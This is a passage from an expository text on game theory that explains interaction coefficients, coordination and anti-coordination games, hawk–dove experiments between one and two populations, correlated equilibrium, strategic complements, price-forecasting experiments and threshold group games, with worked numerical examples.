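Both coefficients are now +5/4. The drivers want to follow the same rule, but each prefers the one that lets them go first. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2025), in *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination*, use the same renaming to turn every hawk–dove game into a coordination game. Like Lewis's redescription of the telephone call, the renaming works only if the players can tell their roles apart, as members of two separate populations can. Within a single population, hawk–dove remains an anti-coordination game.

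Renaming one player's actions flips the signs of both κ1 and κ2, so the sign of the product κ1κ2 stays the same. Measuring one player's payoffs in a different unit doesn't change it either. The other facts that matter are the sizes of κ1 relative to h1 and of κ2 relative to h2, because a player whose h is larger in size than their κ has a dominant strategy. Marris, Gemp and Piliouras (2023), in *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games*, reduce the eight payoffs of such a game to two angles, one per player, without changing its equilibria. Each angle is equivalent to the ratio of that player's h to κ together with the signs of h and κ.

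If κ1κ2 is positive and each player's κ is larger in absolute value than their h, the game is a coordination game, perhaps after renaming one player's actions. It has two pure equilibria and one mixed equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium, player 2 plays A with probability x2* = 1/2 − h1/(2κ1), which leaves player 1 indifferent, and player 1 plays A with probability x1* = 1/2 − h2/(2κ2), which leaves player 2 indifferent.

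### Matching pennies

If the product is negative, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ, so κ1 = 1, κ2 = −1 and every other coefficient is zero.

If both players show heads, player 2 gains 2 points by switching to tails. Player 1 then gains 2 by switching too, player 2 gains 2 by returning to heads, and player 1 gains 2 by doing the same. Both are showing heads again, and each switch was a best reply, so the game has no pure equilibrium. In its only equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin.

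For any two tables, the gains around this loop add up to 4(κ1 − κ2), because the h terms cancel. A potential must return to its starting value after a full loop, so a game has one only if κ1 = κ2. Szabó and Király (2025), in *Orthogonal elementary interactions for bimatrix games*, reach the same result by splitting the interaction into a part the players share, (κ1 + κ2)/2, and a matching-pennies part, (κ1 − κ2)/2, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. When each player has two strategies, only the matching-pennies part can prevent a potential.

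If the two coefficients have the same sign but different sizes, the rescaling used for networks of unequal players makes the coefficients equal, so best replies cannot cycle. If the signs differ, no positive rescaling makes them equal.

A negative product does not guarantee a cycle. If a sponsor pays player 1 a point for showing heads, h1 rises to 1/2, but the cycle survives because κ1 is larger than h1. In the new equilibrium, player 1 still shows heads half the time, while player 2 shows heads only a quarter of the time, which exactly offsets the sponsor's point. If the sponsor pays 3 points, h1 is 3/2 and heads becomes player 1's dominant strategy. Player 2 then plays tails, and neither player gains by switching.

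With the payment of 3 points, the gains around the loop are 2, −1, 2 and 5, which still add up to 8. Players who sometimes make mistakes therefore go round the loop more often in one direction than in the other. *Congestion phenomena caused by matching pennies in evolutionary games* (2015) shows the effect of this circulation on a square lattice, in a hawk–dove game with a matching-pennies term between players on black and white squares. If h is not zero, the circulation slows down more at one of the two mismatched outcomes, so pairs spend more time there. One chessboard pattern then spreads at the expense of the other, although neither has a higher total payoff. Near the critical noise, the population's average payoff is higher because fewer borders remain between the two patterns.

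### Conformists and rebels

Players can also want different things even when they have the same options and live in the same network. *Fashion, Cooperation, and Social Interactions* (Cao, Gao and colleagues, 2012) models conformists, who want to wear what their neighbours wear, and rebels, who want to wear something else. Two conformists play a coordination game, two rebels play an anti-coordination game, and a conformist and a rebel play matching pennies.

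Cao and colleagues simulated 1,681 people on a grid where everyone had eight neighbours. A person counted as satisfied if at least half of their neighbours wore what that person wanted them to wear. At the start, when choices were random, about 64 per cent were satisfied. After up to 500 rounds in which dissatisfied people could switch, an average of 97 per cent were satisfied across all mixtures of the two types and all switching probabilities. Most combinations reached an equilibrium. The exceptions had many rebels who nearly all revised at once, which can make them switch back and forth together.

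*Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) lets each player have a different payoff table. The sign of a player's κ determines whether they are a coordinator or an anti-coordinator, and a player with |h| ≥ |κ| is "stubborn" and always plays the same action. Any such game has the same equilibria as one with only conformists, rebels and stubborn players. To build that game, we give a coordinator whose threshold isn't one half extra stubborn neighbours, who shift the majority by the right amount.

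An equilibrium exists if no coordinator is linked to an anti-coordinator. One also exists if, for one of the strategies, at least half of each coordinator's links go to other coordinators or to stubborn players committed to that strategy. The coordinators can then all settle on that strategy whatever the anti-coordinators do.

A small group can prevent a whole network from having an equilibrium. Suppose that a rebel has three neighbours: a stubborn A player, a stubborn B player and a conformist who has no other neighbours. The stubborn neighbours cancel out, so the rebel always wants to differ from the conformist, who always wants to match the rebel. If the types are scattered at random, a random network with few links per person almost surely contains such a group as it grows. Cao, Sánchez and Zhang therefore conclude that equilibria almost surely disappear. The grid in the fashion simulations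 could not contain such a group, because the group requires people with an odd number of neighbours.

A local trap need not make the whole population fluctuate, however. For the population's average behaviour, Cao, Sánchez and Zhang derive approximate equations in which lasting cycles require the number of conformist–rebel links to exceed

2√(conformist–conformist links × rebel–rebel links).

If people formed links at random, the two sides would be equal on average, however many conformists and rebels there were. Cycles therefore occur only if the two types meet more often than they would by chance, as followers and trendsetters might. Conformists must also be more closely linked to their own type than rebels are to theirs. Otherwise the rebels damp the swings and the population settles at a mixture.

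Even these cycles fade without a network. *From Discrete to Continuous Binary Best-Response Dynamics* (2023) proves that in a well-mixed population of coordinators and anti-coordinators, endless fluctuations almost surely vanish as the population grows. Everyone responds to the same overall share of A players, and a single share can rise or fall but cannot move in a loop as two separate shares can.

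### Hawks and doves in one population or two

Suppose that every member of one large population meets only members of another. Let x1 and x2 be the shares playing A in each. The replicator equation becomes

- dx1/dt = 4κ1·x1(1 − x1)(x2 − x2*)
- dx2/dt = 4κ2·x2(1 − x2)(x1 − x1*)

Each population now responds to the other population's mixture, not its own. In matching pennies, with κ1 positive and κ2 negative, when most of population 1 plays heads, tails spreads in population 2, which then makes tails spread in population 1, and so on. The shares cycle around the even split forever.

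In hawk–dove both coefficients are negative. If population 1 has slightly too many hawks, the share of hawks in population 2 falls. Population 1 then meets more doves, so its hawks do even better. The two populations move apart until one is all hawks and the other all doves. In a single population, extra hawks reduce their own advantage, mostly by meeting one another, so the population returns to its original mixture.

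Let e1 and e2 be the gaps between each population's share of hawks and x*, and let r = 4|κ|x*(1 − x*). Near the mixed point, each gap changes at a rate of −r times the other gap, so the sum e1 + e2 shrinks at rate r while the difference e1 − e2 grows at rate r. A single population has only one share, so no difference can develop. We can also explain the split by exchanging the names "hawk" and "dove" in one population. This makes κ positive in both populations, and the mixed point of a coordination game is unstable.

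Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested this prediction with 12 students in each of seven sessions and 10 in an eighth. A dove earned 3 points against a hawk and 9 against another dove, while a hawk earned 15 against a dove and nothing against another hawk. These payoffs are those of hawk–dove with a prize of 12, an injury of 18 and 3 points added to every payoff, so κ is −2.25 and x* is 2/3.

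Each session had 20 periods of two minutes. The students could switch strategy at any moment and continuously saw their payoffs and their opponents' average choice. In ten periods, each student played everyone else. In the other ten, the group was split in half, and each student played only the other half. Half the sessions began with the first arrangement and half with the second. The instructions mentioned both arrangements, but the students didn't know which was in force, and the screen looked the same in both.

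| | one population | two populations |
|---|---|---|
| predicted share of hawks overall | 67% | 50% |
| observed share of hawks | 67% within seconds | jumped to 67% or more, then fell about halfway to 50% |
| gap between the two halves at the end | 23 percentage points | 60 percentage points |
| predicted earnings, as a share of the maximum | 56% | 100% |
| earnings at the end, as a share of the maximum | 55% | 77% |

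With one population, the gap between the two halves was 23 points, close to the gap of about 21 points that chance alone should produce between halves of this size. With two populations, the gap grew steadily. By the end, about one player in the hawkish half and one or two in the dovish half were still playing the other strategy. The students could not have planned the split, because they did not know there were two halves. Those in the dovish half accepted 3 points against their opponents' 15 because playing hawk as well would have earned them less.

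The computer gave every student a random strategy at the start of each period, which let Oprea and colleagues test what determines which side becomes hawkish. In some periods, one half started above two-thirds hawks and the other below. If this start favoured the half that had been hawkish in the previous period, that half became hawkish again about 90 per cent of the time. If it favoured the other half, each half was about equally likely to become hawkish. Other starting mixtures had no detectable effect. The initial jump in hawk play is harder to explain with evolutionary theory, and Oprea and colleagues suggest that the two sides briefly fought "vendettas".

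Most real groups lie between these extremes, since people deal with both insiders and outsiders. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016) model this in *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk-dove games* by giving weight to both kinds of meeting. With the payoffs of Oprea and colleagues, the replicator equation gives three outcomes:

- **Outsiders have less than half the weight.** Both populations settle at two-thirds hawks, because extra hawks in one population harm their own side's hawks most.
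- **Outsiders have between one half and two-thirds.** One population becomes all hawks while the other stays mixed. At a weight of 60 per cent, the second population has about 17 per cent hawks.
- **Outsiders have more than two-thirds.** One population becomes all hawks and the other all doves.

The intermediate outcome appears in neither standard model. Benndorf and colleagues ran a continuous-time experiment, and the data largely confirmed their theory. Noise lowers the share of hawks in a single population when x* is above one half, and it should also make the split between two populations less extreme. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017) found both effects. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) later ran an experiment with 48 variants of such games and again found broad agreement with the theory, but also several systematic deviations.

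### Ownership, traffic lights and private advice

Two populations can settle into roles without knowing it, and so can members of one population if they can see some difference between themselves. Maynard Smith called a difference an uncorrelated asymmetry if it affects neither who would win a fight nor how much the prize is worth, such as which animal arrived first. Suppose everyone plays hawk as the owner of a territory and dove as the intruder, and each animal is the owner in half of its contests. We can use the payoffs of Oprea and colleagues to compare what a newcomer would earn in this population.

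| the newcomer's strategy | as owner | as intruder | average |
|---|---|---|---|
| hawk as owner, dove as intruder | 15 | 3 | 9 |
| always hawk | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| always dove | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| dove as owner, hawk as intruder | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

The ownership rule beats every alternative, so it is evolutionarily stable. Because nobody fights, it also pays 9 on average, compared with 5 in a population that ignores ownership and mixes hawks and doves. The opposite rule, under which intruders take over and owners leave, is stable for the same reason and pays just as much. The payoffs alone therefore cannot explain why owners usually win.

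In practice it is hard to show that an asymmetry is uncorrelated. Nick Davies reported in 1978 that resident male speckled wood butterflies always won contests over sunlit patches on the forest floor, even when they had settled there only because he had removed the previous resident. Later researchers suggested that basking made residents warmer and so better able to fight.

An asymmetry that does affect payoffs can still help players coordinate. In *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq study two populations that compete for a scarce resource. Making one population stronger reduces the weaker one's loss from miscoordination, and they show that such inequality need not make coordination failures worse.

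A traffic light gives different roles to two drivers who are otherwise in the same position. One gets a green light and the other a red, and neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys. In 1974 the economist Robert Aumann generalised this idea as the correlated equilibrium. As Marris and colleagues describe it, a mediator draws a combination of strategies from a publicly known distribution and privately tells each player which strategy to play. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying when the others obey.

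Private advice can give players higher average payoffs than a traffic light that both of them see. In one version of hawk–dove, two hawks get 0 each, a hawk gets 7 against a dove, a dove gets 2 against a hawk, and two doves get 6 each. A fair traffic light gives each player (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 on average, slightly less than the 4.67 they get in the mixed equilibrium, because the players are never both doves under the light.

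Suppose that a mediator picks hawk–dove, dove–hawk or dove–dove with equal probability and tells each player only their own part. A player told to play hawk knows that the other is a dove, and earns 7 by obeying and 6 by switching to dove. For a player told to play dove, the other is equally likely to be a hawk or a dove, so obeying earns (2 + 6)/2 = 4 and switching to hawk earns (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5. Both players therefore obey, and each earns 5 on average.

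### When miscoordination lasts

The mixed point of a coordination game is unstable under both the replicator equation and best replies, as is that of hawk–dove between two populations. Arigapudi and colleagues challenge this prediction for people who learn what others do from a limited number of observations. In their model, new players continually replace old ones. Each newcomer watches a few random opponents, chooses the best reply to what they saw, and keeps to it.

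Suppose that matching on A gives a payoff of 1.5, matching on B gives 1 and a mismatch gives nothing, so that x* is 40 per cent. Let 55 per cent of newcomers watch two opponents and the rest watch a very large number. Someone who has watched two opponents plays A after seeing even one A, because 1.5 is more than 1. Someone who has watched a very large number plays B as long as fewer than 40 per cent play A.

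If 18 per cent of the population plays A, a sample of two contains at least one A about 33 per cent of the time. The share of newcomers who choose A is then 0.55 × 0.33, or 18 per cent, so the population share stays the same. This share is also stable, because slightly more than 10 per cent of newcomers choose A when the population share is 10 per cent, and slightly fewer than 25 per cent do when it is 25 per cent. At 18 per cent, about 30 per cent of meetings end in a mismatch. This is not a Nash equilibrium, since A players earn an average of 0.27 and B players 0.82.

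The result depends on the mixture of sample sizes. If everyone watched two opponents, A would take over. If everyone had a very large sample, a population starting at 18 per cent would abandon A. Arigapudi and colleagues prove three general results:

- If everyone observes the same number of opponents, and that number is at least two, no mixed state is stable.
- If some players observe few opponents and others many, a mixed state can be stable against small disturbances. It is enough that a single sighting of the better match changes the choice of those with small samples, and that their share falls within a certain range.
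- Almost every starting point leads to miscoordination only under much narrower conditions. The two sides must prefer different matches, many players must observe just one opponent, and others must observe more, but few enough for one unusual observation to change their choice.

In an example of the third case, one side values its favourite match five times as much as the other match, and the other side has the opposite preference. Half of each population observes one opponent and half observes five. From nearly any start, 63 per cent of one side and 37 per cent of the other end up playing A. The hawk–dove game of Oprea and colleagues cannot meet this condition with any mixture of sample sizes. Playing hawk instead of dove gains 6 against a dove and loses 3 against a hawk, and this two-to-one ratio is too small. Their finding that two populations move apart is therefore compatible with the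 model.

Unequal noise has a similar effect under the logit rule. In a game where matching on A gives a payoff of 2.5 and matching on B gives 1, Arigapudi and colleagues looked for stable states in which each strategy has at least 10 per cent of the players. If everyone has the same noise K, such a state exists only when K is at least 1. At that level, 27 per cent of players would choose A even when almost everyone else plays B. But if 55 per cent of players have a K of 0.55 and the rest have a K of 0.01, a state with 21 per cent A players is stable, and only 8 per cent of players would choose A when almost everyone else plays B.

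The evidence that such states occur outside the model is indirect. Arigapudi and colleagues suggest the markets for houses and used cars as examples, where professionals who have seen many deals bargain with people who have seen very few. They cite a study by Bradley Larsen of wholesale used-car auctions, in which bargaining failed about 35 per cent of the time when the highest bid was below the seller's reserve price. Bargaining can also fail because neither side knows what the car is worth to the other, although Larsen attributes only a small part of the loss to this. In laboratory data, players appear to rely on 3 to 12 observations, but the strongest form of the result requires many players who rely on only one. To test the result, Arigapudi and colleagues propose an experiment in which the game changes every round and each player sees only what the opponent did the last time they played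 that game.

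## More strategies, graded choices and larger groups

In every game so far, each player has had two strategies and payoffs have come from meetings in pairs. But people also choose among several languages, set prices on a scale, and join projects that need a certain number of people. A single κ cannot describe all of these situations, but the idea behind it still applies, because we can still ask how one player's incentive changes when another player changes their choice.

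### One coefficient for each pair of strategies

Suppose two players each choose A, B or C in a symmetric game. Nine payoffs now describe the game, with rows for a player's own choice and columns for the other player's.

| | A | B | C | row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| **B** | 2 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| **C** | 7 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| **column average** | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Szabó and Király split such a table by the same steps that isolate κ when there are two strategies. From each payoff we subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, and then add back the overall average, 5. For A against B this gives 3 − 6 − 4 + 5 = −2. The full remainder is:

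| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| **B** | −4 | 5 | −1 |
| **C** | 2 | −3 | 1 |

Every row and column now sums to zero, so only the joint effect of the two choices is left. With two strategies, the entries for A against B and B against A would both be −κ. Here they are −2 and −4. Their average is −3, and reversing its sign gives the coefficient for that pair, κAB = 3. The same steps give κAC = −1 and κBC = 2. The diagonal needs no separate coefficients, because each diagonal entry is the sum of the coefficients of the pairs that include that strategy. For B this is 3 + 2 = 5.

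Each coefficient measures the strength of a small coordination game between two strategies, in which the third always yields zero. Szabó and Király call these "voluntary coordination games" because a player can use the third strategy to stay out. In the example, the payoffs reward matching for the pairs A–B and B–C, but differing for the pair A–C.

A pair's coefficient can differ from the κ of the game that remains when we delete the third strategy. Without B, the κ for A and C is (9 − 6 − 7 + 5)/4 = 1/4, which is positive, although κAC is −1. The two numbers differ because the averages we subtracted include B, and A and C both do badly against B, so by comparison they do well against each other. In a three-strategy game, the κ of a pair on its own equals its coefficient plus a quarter of the sum of the other two coefficients, here −1 + 5/4. Adding or removing an option can therefore reverse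 the sign of κ for two strategies whose payoffs against each other have not changed.

The signs of the interaction terms can also differ within one game, so classifying it requires a rule. Király and Szabó (2017), in *Evolutionary games with coordination and self-dependent interactions*, classify games by the largest entry in the symmetric part of the remainder. If it lies on the diagonal, they call the game a coordination game, and at low noise one strategy covers a lattice. If it lies off the diagonal, two strategies form a chessboard pattern. The largest entry in the example is B's diagonal entry, 5, so the example is a coordination game by this rule despite the negative κAC.

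Adding strategies weakens coordination even if their payoff is zero. Király and Szabó describe games on a square lattice in which one pair of strategies has a coefficient of 1 and all the others have zero payoff. With only the two coordinated strategies, order breaks down at a noise level K of about 2.27. With very many strategies, it breaks down at about 2 divided by the natural logarithm of their number, which is 0.29 for a thousand. Players who choose at random spread over all the strategies, so they rarely meet someone using either of the coordinated ones. In simulations, the breakdown became abrupt with more than about 27 strategies.

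A tax on taking part has a similar effect. Suppose players who choose either coordinated strategy are taxed 0.6 for each neighbour. Two matched neighbours would still earn 0.4 each, and neither would gain by withdrawing alone. But at low noise the population ends up playing the neutral strategies, because the potential is higher when nobody takes part. Király and Szabó put the boundary between coordination and withdrawal at a tax of half the reward for matching.

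### The part that goes round in circles

Subtracting the symmetric part from the remainder leaves 1 for A against B, 1 for B against C and 1 for C against A, with −1 for each reverse pairing. This is rock–paper–scissors, in which each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the other.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a win pays 1, a loss pays −1 and a tie pays 0. All the averages and all three pair coefficients are zero. If we delete one strategy, the κ of the remaining pair is zero and one strategy dominates, as paper does when the only options are rock and paper. The best reply to rock is paper and the worst is scissors, so a player wants neither to match nor simply to differ, and the sign of κ can't describe that incentive.

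Szabó and Király trace what happens when players take turns to improve their payoffs. If one shows rock and the other scissors, the loser switches to paper and gains 2 points. The player with rock is now losing and gains 2 by switching to scissors. After six such switches, both players are back where they began, with a combined gain of 12. Every step in this loop is a gain, so the game has no potential, as in matching pennies. Unlike matching pennies, rock–paper–scissors doesn't need players with different roles to have such a loop, because it has a third strategy.

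To find the strength of the cycle in a three-strategy game, we add the payoffs of A against B, B against C and C against A, subtract the three reverse payoffs, and divide by 6. In the example, the first sum is 3 + 4 + 7 = 14 and the second is 2 + 0 + 6 = 8, so the strength is 1. Row and column averages cancel because each strategy appears once as a row and once as a column in both sums. The game has a potential exactly when the two sums are equal.

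The number of possible cycles grows quickly with the number of strategies, and a game with ten strategies has 45 pair coefficients and 36 independent cycles. To measure how cyclic a game is, Szabó and Király divide the sum of the squared entries of the cyclic part by the sum of all the squared payoffs. In the example this is 6/301, or 2 per cent. The measure depends on the average payoff, which has no effect on incentives. Subtracting 5 from every payoff first raises the share to 8 per cent.

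Although κ does not describe the cycle, its sign can determine whether a population spirals away from the even mixture or toward it. Suppose that a tie in rock–paper–scissors has a payoff of 0.3 instead of 0. Each pair coefficient is then 0.1, a third of the payoff for a tie. If the three strategies start with nearly equal shares, the replicator equation makes the shares circle the even mixture about once every 11 units of time. If rock has slightly more than a third of the population, rock players tie slightly more often and earn slightly more from ties, so the imbalance also grows. Near the even mixture it grows at rate κ, which makes each lap about three times as wide as the last. If the payoff for a tie is −0.3, κ is −0.1 and each lap shrinks to about a third of the width of the last. If the payoff is 0, the laps neither grow nor shrink.

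### Choices on a scale

With two strategies coded as −1 and +1, κ is the amount by which a player's incentive to raise their choice by one unit increases when the other player's choice rises by one unit. The same definition works when players choose prices, quantities or hours of effort. If s is a player's own choice and s′ is the other's, κ becomes the cross-derivative of the payoff, the rate at which the gain from a small increase in s changes as s′ rises.

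Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983), in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, distinguished strategic complements, where the cross-derivative is positive, from strategic substitutes, where it is negative. The mathematician Donald Topkis had already studied games with strategic complements in the late 1970s, and economists now call them supermodular games.

A simple payoff shows how the sign and size work:

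payoff = αs − s²/2 + βss′.

Here α is the player's own reason to choose a high s, the squared term makes each further unit less attractive, and β is the cross-derivative. Another unit of s adds α − s + βs′, so the best reply is s = α + βs′. If both players do this, each chooses

s = α/(1 − β).

Suppose a subsidy raises α by 1 for both players. Without interaction, each would raise s by 1. If β is 0.5, each then raises s by another 0.5 in response to the other's increase, then by 0.25, and so on, for a total of 2. If β is −0.5, the adjustments are 1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to two-thirds. At these values, complements double the effect of the subsidy and substitutes cut it by a third. The same amplification appeared as a social multiplier when people made noisy choices between two options.

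If β lies between −1 and 1, there is only one equilibrium, whatever its sign. Larger values bring back the types of game familiar from two strategies. Let s lie between 0 and 10:

- With β = 2 and α = −5, the best reply to 10 is 10 and the best reply to 0 is 0, as in a coordination game.
- With β = −2 and α = 15, the best reply to 10 is 0 and the best reply to 0 is 10, as in an anti-coordination game.

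In both cases the players could also both choose 5, but best replies move away from that point after any small disturbance. If β is large enough compared with the squared term to drive the players to the extremes, its sign decides whether they end up at the same extreme or at opposite ones.

### Prices, quantities and the order of the options

The interaction term in the same market can be positive or negative, depending on whether the firms choose prices or quantities. Suppose two firms produce similar goods at no cost. Firm 1 sells q₁ = 10 − 2p₁ + p₂ units, where p₁ and p₂ are the two firms' prices in euros, and firm 2's demand is symmetric. If the firms set prices, the cross-derivative of each firm's profit is +1, because a higher rival price brings in customers and makes it more profitable to charge more. If they instead set quantities and let prices adjust, the same demand gives p₁ =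 10 − (2q₁ + q₂)/3. The cross-derivative is then −1/3, because a larger rival output lowers the price a firm gets for each extra unit.

This difference matters because a firm that fixes its price lets its sales vary, while a firm that fixes its output lets its price vary. The sign of the interaction also affects other decisions. Suppose a firm can pay a fixed sum to lower its production costs, which would lead it to charge less. With strategic complements, its rival responds by cutting its own price, which reduces the benefit of the investment. Bulow and colleagues conclude that firms in such markets have a strategic reason to underinvest, whereas earlier work had emphasised building excess capacity to keep competitors out.

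Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, survey the results that follow from the sign of the interaction term alone. A game of strategic complements always has a pure equilibrium, and its equilibria include a highest and a lowest. A change that strengthens everyone's incentive to choose more raises both. If each player also benefits when the others choose more, the highest equilibrium is the best one for everyone. In the example with β = 2, each player earns 100 when both choose 10 and nothing when both choose 0.

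Strategic substitutes offer fewer guarantees. With two players, reversing the scale on which we measure one player's choice changes the sign of the cross-derivative, so all these results apply. This is the graded version of renaming one player's strategies. The reversal generally fails with three players, for the same reason that three players in a triangle cannot all differ. A pure equilibrium may not exist, and *"Strategic supplements" in games with polylinear interactions* describes examples without one as "easy to produce". Suppose there are only two options, and Ann wants to differ from Ben, Ben from Carol, and Carol from Ann. At least one of them always wants to switch. The triangle in the section on networks did have equilibria, because there each player's wish to differ from a neighbour was mutual.

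Vives and Vravosinos warn that most games become games of strategic complements if a researcher may put each player's options in any order after finding the equilibria. A positive sign is informative when the options have a natural order that does not depend on the equilibria, such as prices from low to high.

With such an order, researchers can look for the sign of the interaction in data. Vives and Vravosinos cite work by Mary Amiti and colleagues on Belgian manufacturers, which found strong complementarity in pricing overall. Large firms responded strongly to their competitors' prices, while small firms did not respond. An industry-wide average would therefore describe neither group well.

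### Forecasting prices with opposite feedback

To isolate the effect of the sign, an experiment should reverse it and keep everything else the same. Peter Heemeijer, Cars Hommes, Jan Tuinstra and Joep Sonnemans did this at the University of Amsterdam in February 2003 (*Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, 2004). In their experiment, 78 people, mostly students, forecast prices in 13 artificial markets of six people each. They made one forecast in each of 50 periods, could not see one another's forecasts, and earned up to half a euro for an accurate one.

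The average forecast determined the price:

- In six markets, price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast). The model is a farm market, where producers who expect a high price grow more and so push the price down.
- In seven markets, price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3). The model is a market for shares, where traders who expect a high price buy more and so push the price up.

The computer added a small random amount to each price. In both kinds of market, 60 is the only forecast that, if everyone makes it, comes true apart from this noise. A rise of 21 in the average forecast raises the price by 20 in the share markets and lowers it by 20 in the farm markets. Participants knew in general terms what kind of market they were in, but not the formulas.

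| | negative feedback (farm market) | positive feedback (share market) |
|---|---|---|
| first period in which at least four of the six forecasts were typically within 5 per cent of the price | 8 | 4 |
| price | close to 60, mostly before period 10 | drifted slowly above and below 60 |
| effect of one person's wild forecast | small and brief | sometimes lasting swings |

People who faced positive feedback thus agreed sooner, but on the wrong price. Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, describes a typical market in which their forecasts came together near 30 within two or three periods. With negative feedback, forecasts took about ten periods to come together, but they settled on the correct price of 60.

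The payoffs explain the difference. If all six people forecast 40, the price with positive feedback is 41, so everyone is nearly right and has little reason to change. With negative feedback the price is 79, and everyone is badly wrong. When everyone makes the same error, they therefore lose very little in a share market but a lot in a farm market, where a shared forecast avoids large losses only if it is close to 60. Most participants in both treatments earned close to the maximum, so those in the share markets lost little by being far from 60.

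The formulas alone would not have produced such different speeds. If everyone had forecast the last price, the gap between the price and 60 would have shrunk by about 5 per cent a period in both treatments, and a gap of 20 would have taken all 50 periods to fall below 2. But in the farm markets the price jumped from one side of 60 to the other at the start, so people learned not to repeat the last price. In the share markets, repeating the last price or extending the latest trend worked well, and people who followed trends made the price overshoot.

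Hommes and Mikhail Anufriev built a model in which people switch among four simple forecasting rules according to how accurate each has recently been. With negative feedback, the model's forecasters mostly adopt a rule that adjusts their last forecast partway towards the latest price. With positive feedback, trend-following rules are accurate enough that forecasters keep using them, which keeps prices swinging. The model reproduced the price paths in both kinds of market.

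The effects in the experiment are equal in size in the price formulas, but the players' best replies differ somewhat because each participant's own forecast is a sixth of the average. If the others' average forecast rose by 1, someone who took this into account would raise her own by 0.94 in a share market and lower it by only 0.68 in a farm market. Participants did not know the formulas, so they probably did not make this calculation, and the gap is too small to explain why one treatment settled on 60 and the other did not.

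The size of the feedback matters too. In a common number-guessing game, people pick numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. This is also positive feedback, but choices usually converge quickly to the equilibrium of zero. Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008), in *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games*, ran experiments to find out why the two designs give such different results and concluded that the strength of the feedback is essential. If everyone guesses 60 in the guessing game, the target is 40, so everyone is off by 20. In the share market, a shared forecast of 0 is also 60 away from the equilibrium, but the price is then about 3, so everyone is off by only 3. Positive feedback therefore holds people at a wrong price only if it is strong enough to make that price nearly come true.

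Colasante, Alfarano and Camacho-Cuena (2018) found a similar contrast between the signs in *The term structure of cross-sectional dispersion of expectations*. They also asked participants for long-run forecasts, and found that the equilibrium price was a good guide only in markets with negative feedback.

### When a group needs two contributors out of three

In a two-player game, a player's incentive changes once, when the other player switches strategies. In a larger group, it changes each time another player switches, and these changes may go in different directions.

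Suppose three neighbours could repair a shared well. The repair takes two people and is worth 4 to each neighbour, whether or not they help. The effort of helping subtracts 1 from a neighbour's payoff, even if nobody else helps. If neither of the others helps, a neighbour who helps loses 1. If one of them helps, her help completes the repair and she gains 3. If both help, her help is unnecessary and she again loses 1. Her incentive to help therefore rises by 4 when the first of the others joins and falls by 4 when the second does.

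Now let groups of three form at random in a large population in which a share x helps. Exactly one of the other two members helps with probability 2x(1 − x), so the average gain from helping is

4 × 2x(1 − x) − 1 = 8x(1 − x) − 1.

The gain from helping is zero at x = 0.15 and x = 0.85, positive between these shares and negative outside them. If fewer than 15 per cent help, helping dies out. From any higher starting point short of everyone helping, the population moves to 85 per cent. While helpers are a minority, each additional helper raises the gain, so the game rewards matching. Once they are a majority, each additional helper lowers the gain, so the game rewards differing. A quarter of the slope of the gain, which serves as a local κ, is 1.4 at x = 0.15 and −1.4 at x = 0.85.

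The number of people that the job needs determines which sign appears.

| helpers needed out of three | gain from helping | what happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4(1 − x)² − 1 | population settles at 50 per cent |
| 2 | 8x(1 − x) − 1 | helping dies out below 15 per cent, otherwise settles at 85 per cent |
| 3 | 4x² − 1 | helping dies out below 50 per cent, otherwise spreads to everyone |

A job that needs one person gives an anti-coordination game like the snowdrift game, and a job that needs everyone gives a coordination game. A job that needs more than one person but not everyone has features of both. Temporary payments that lift the share of helpers, x, past 15 per cent have a lasting effect, as in the stag hunt, but any rise above 85 per cent disappears once the payments stop, as in hawk–dove. The expected benefit of helping, 8x(1 − x), is never more than 2, so if helping costs more than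 that, it dies out from every starting point.

The change of sign also affects whether grouping helpers together raises the average payoff. If a third of the population helps, random groups earn an average of 0.7 per person. Sorting people into groups of only helpers or only non-helpers raises this to 1, because scattered helpers usually fail to reach the threshold. If two-thirds help, sorting lowers the average from 2.3 to 2, because groups of three helpers waste the third person's effort. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, study a related question about cultural groups, using games that range from anti-coordination to coordination. In the standard model, where costs and benefits add up, larger differences between groups always favour traits that benefit the group. They show that such differences can also hinder these traits when payoffs depend on how common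 a behaviour is.

### A potential for groups

Szabó and Király (2025), in *Derivation of potential for group interactions in evolutionary games*, proved that every group game with two strategies has a potential if the players are interchangeable, meaning that a player's payoff depends only on her own strategy and on how many others use each strategy. This holds even if the interaction term changes sign with the number of players who join.

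The proof uses the fact that the gain from switching strategies depends only on how many other players are using each strategy, not on who switches. Any series of switches that returns to its starting point must move between each pair of adjacent numbers of helpers equally often in both directions, so the gains cancel. The potential is therefore the running total of the gains as helpers are added one at a time. For the well, it is 0 with no helpers, −1 with one, 2 with two and 1 with three. The peaks at no helpers and two helpers are the game's two kinds of pure equilibrium.

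Because the game has a potential, its long-run behaviour follows directly from the logit rule. At K = 1, a fixed group of three that revises one at a time has two helpers 82 per cent of the time and completes the repair 92 per cent of the time. Two helpers are more common than none because the potential is higher there, and because there are three ways to choose two helpers but only one way to have none.

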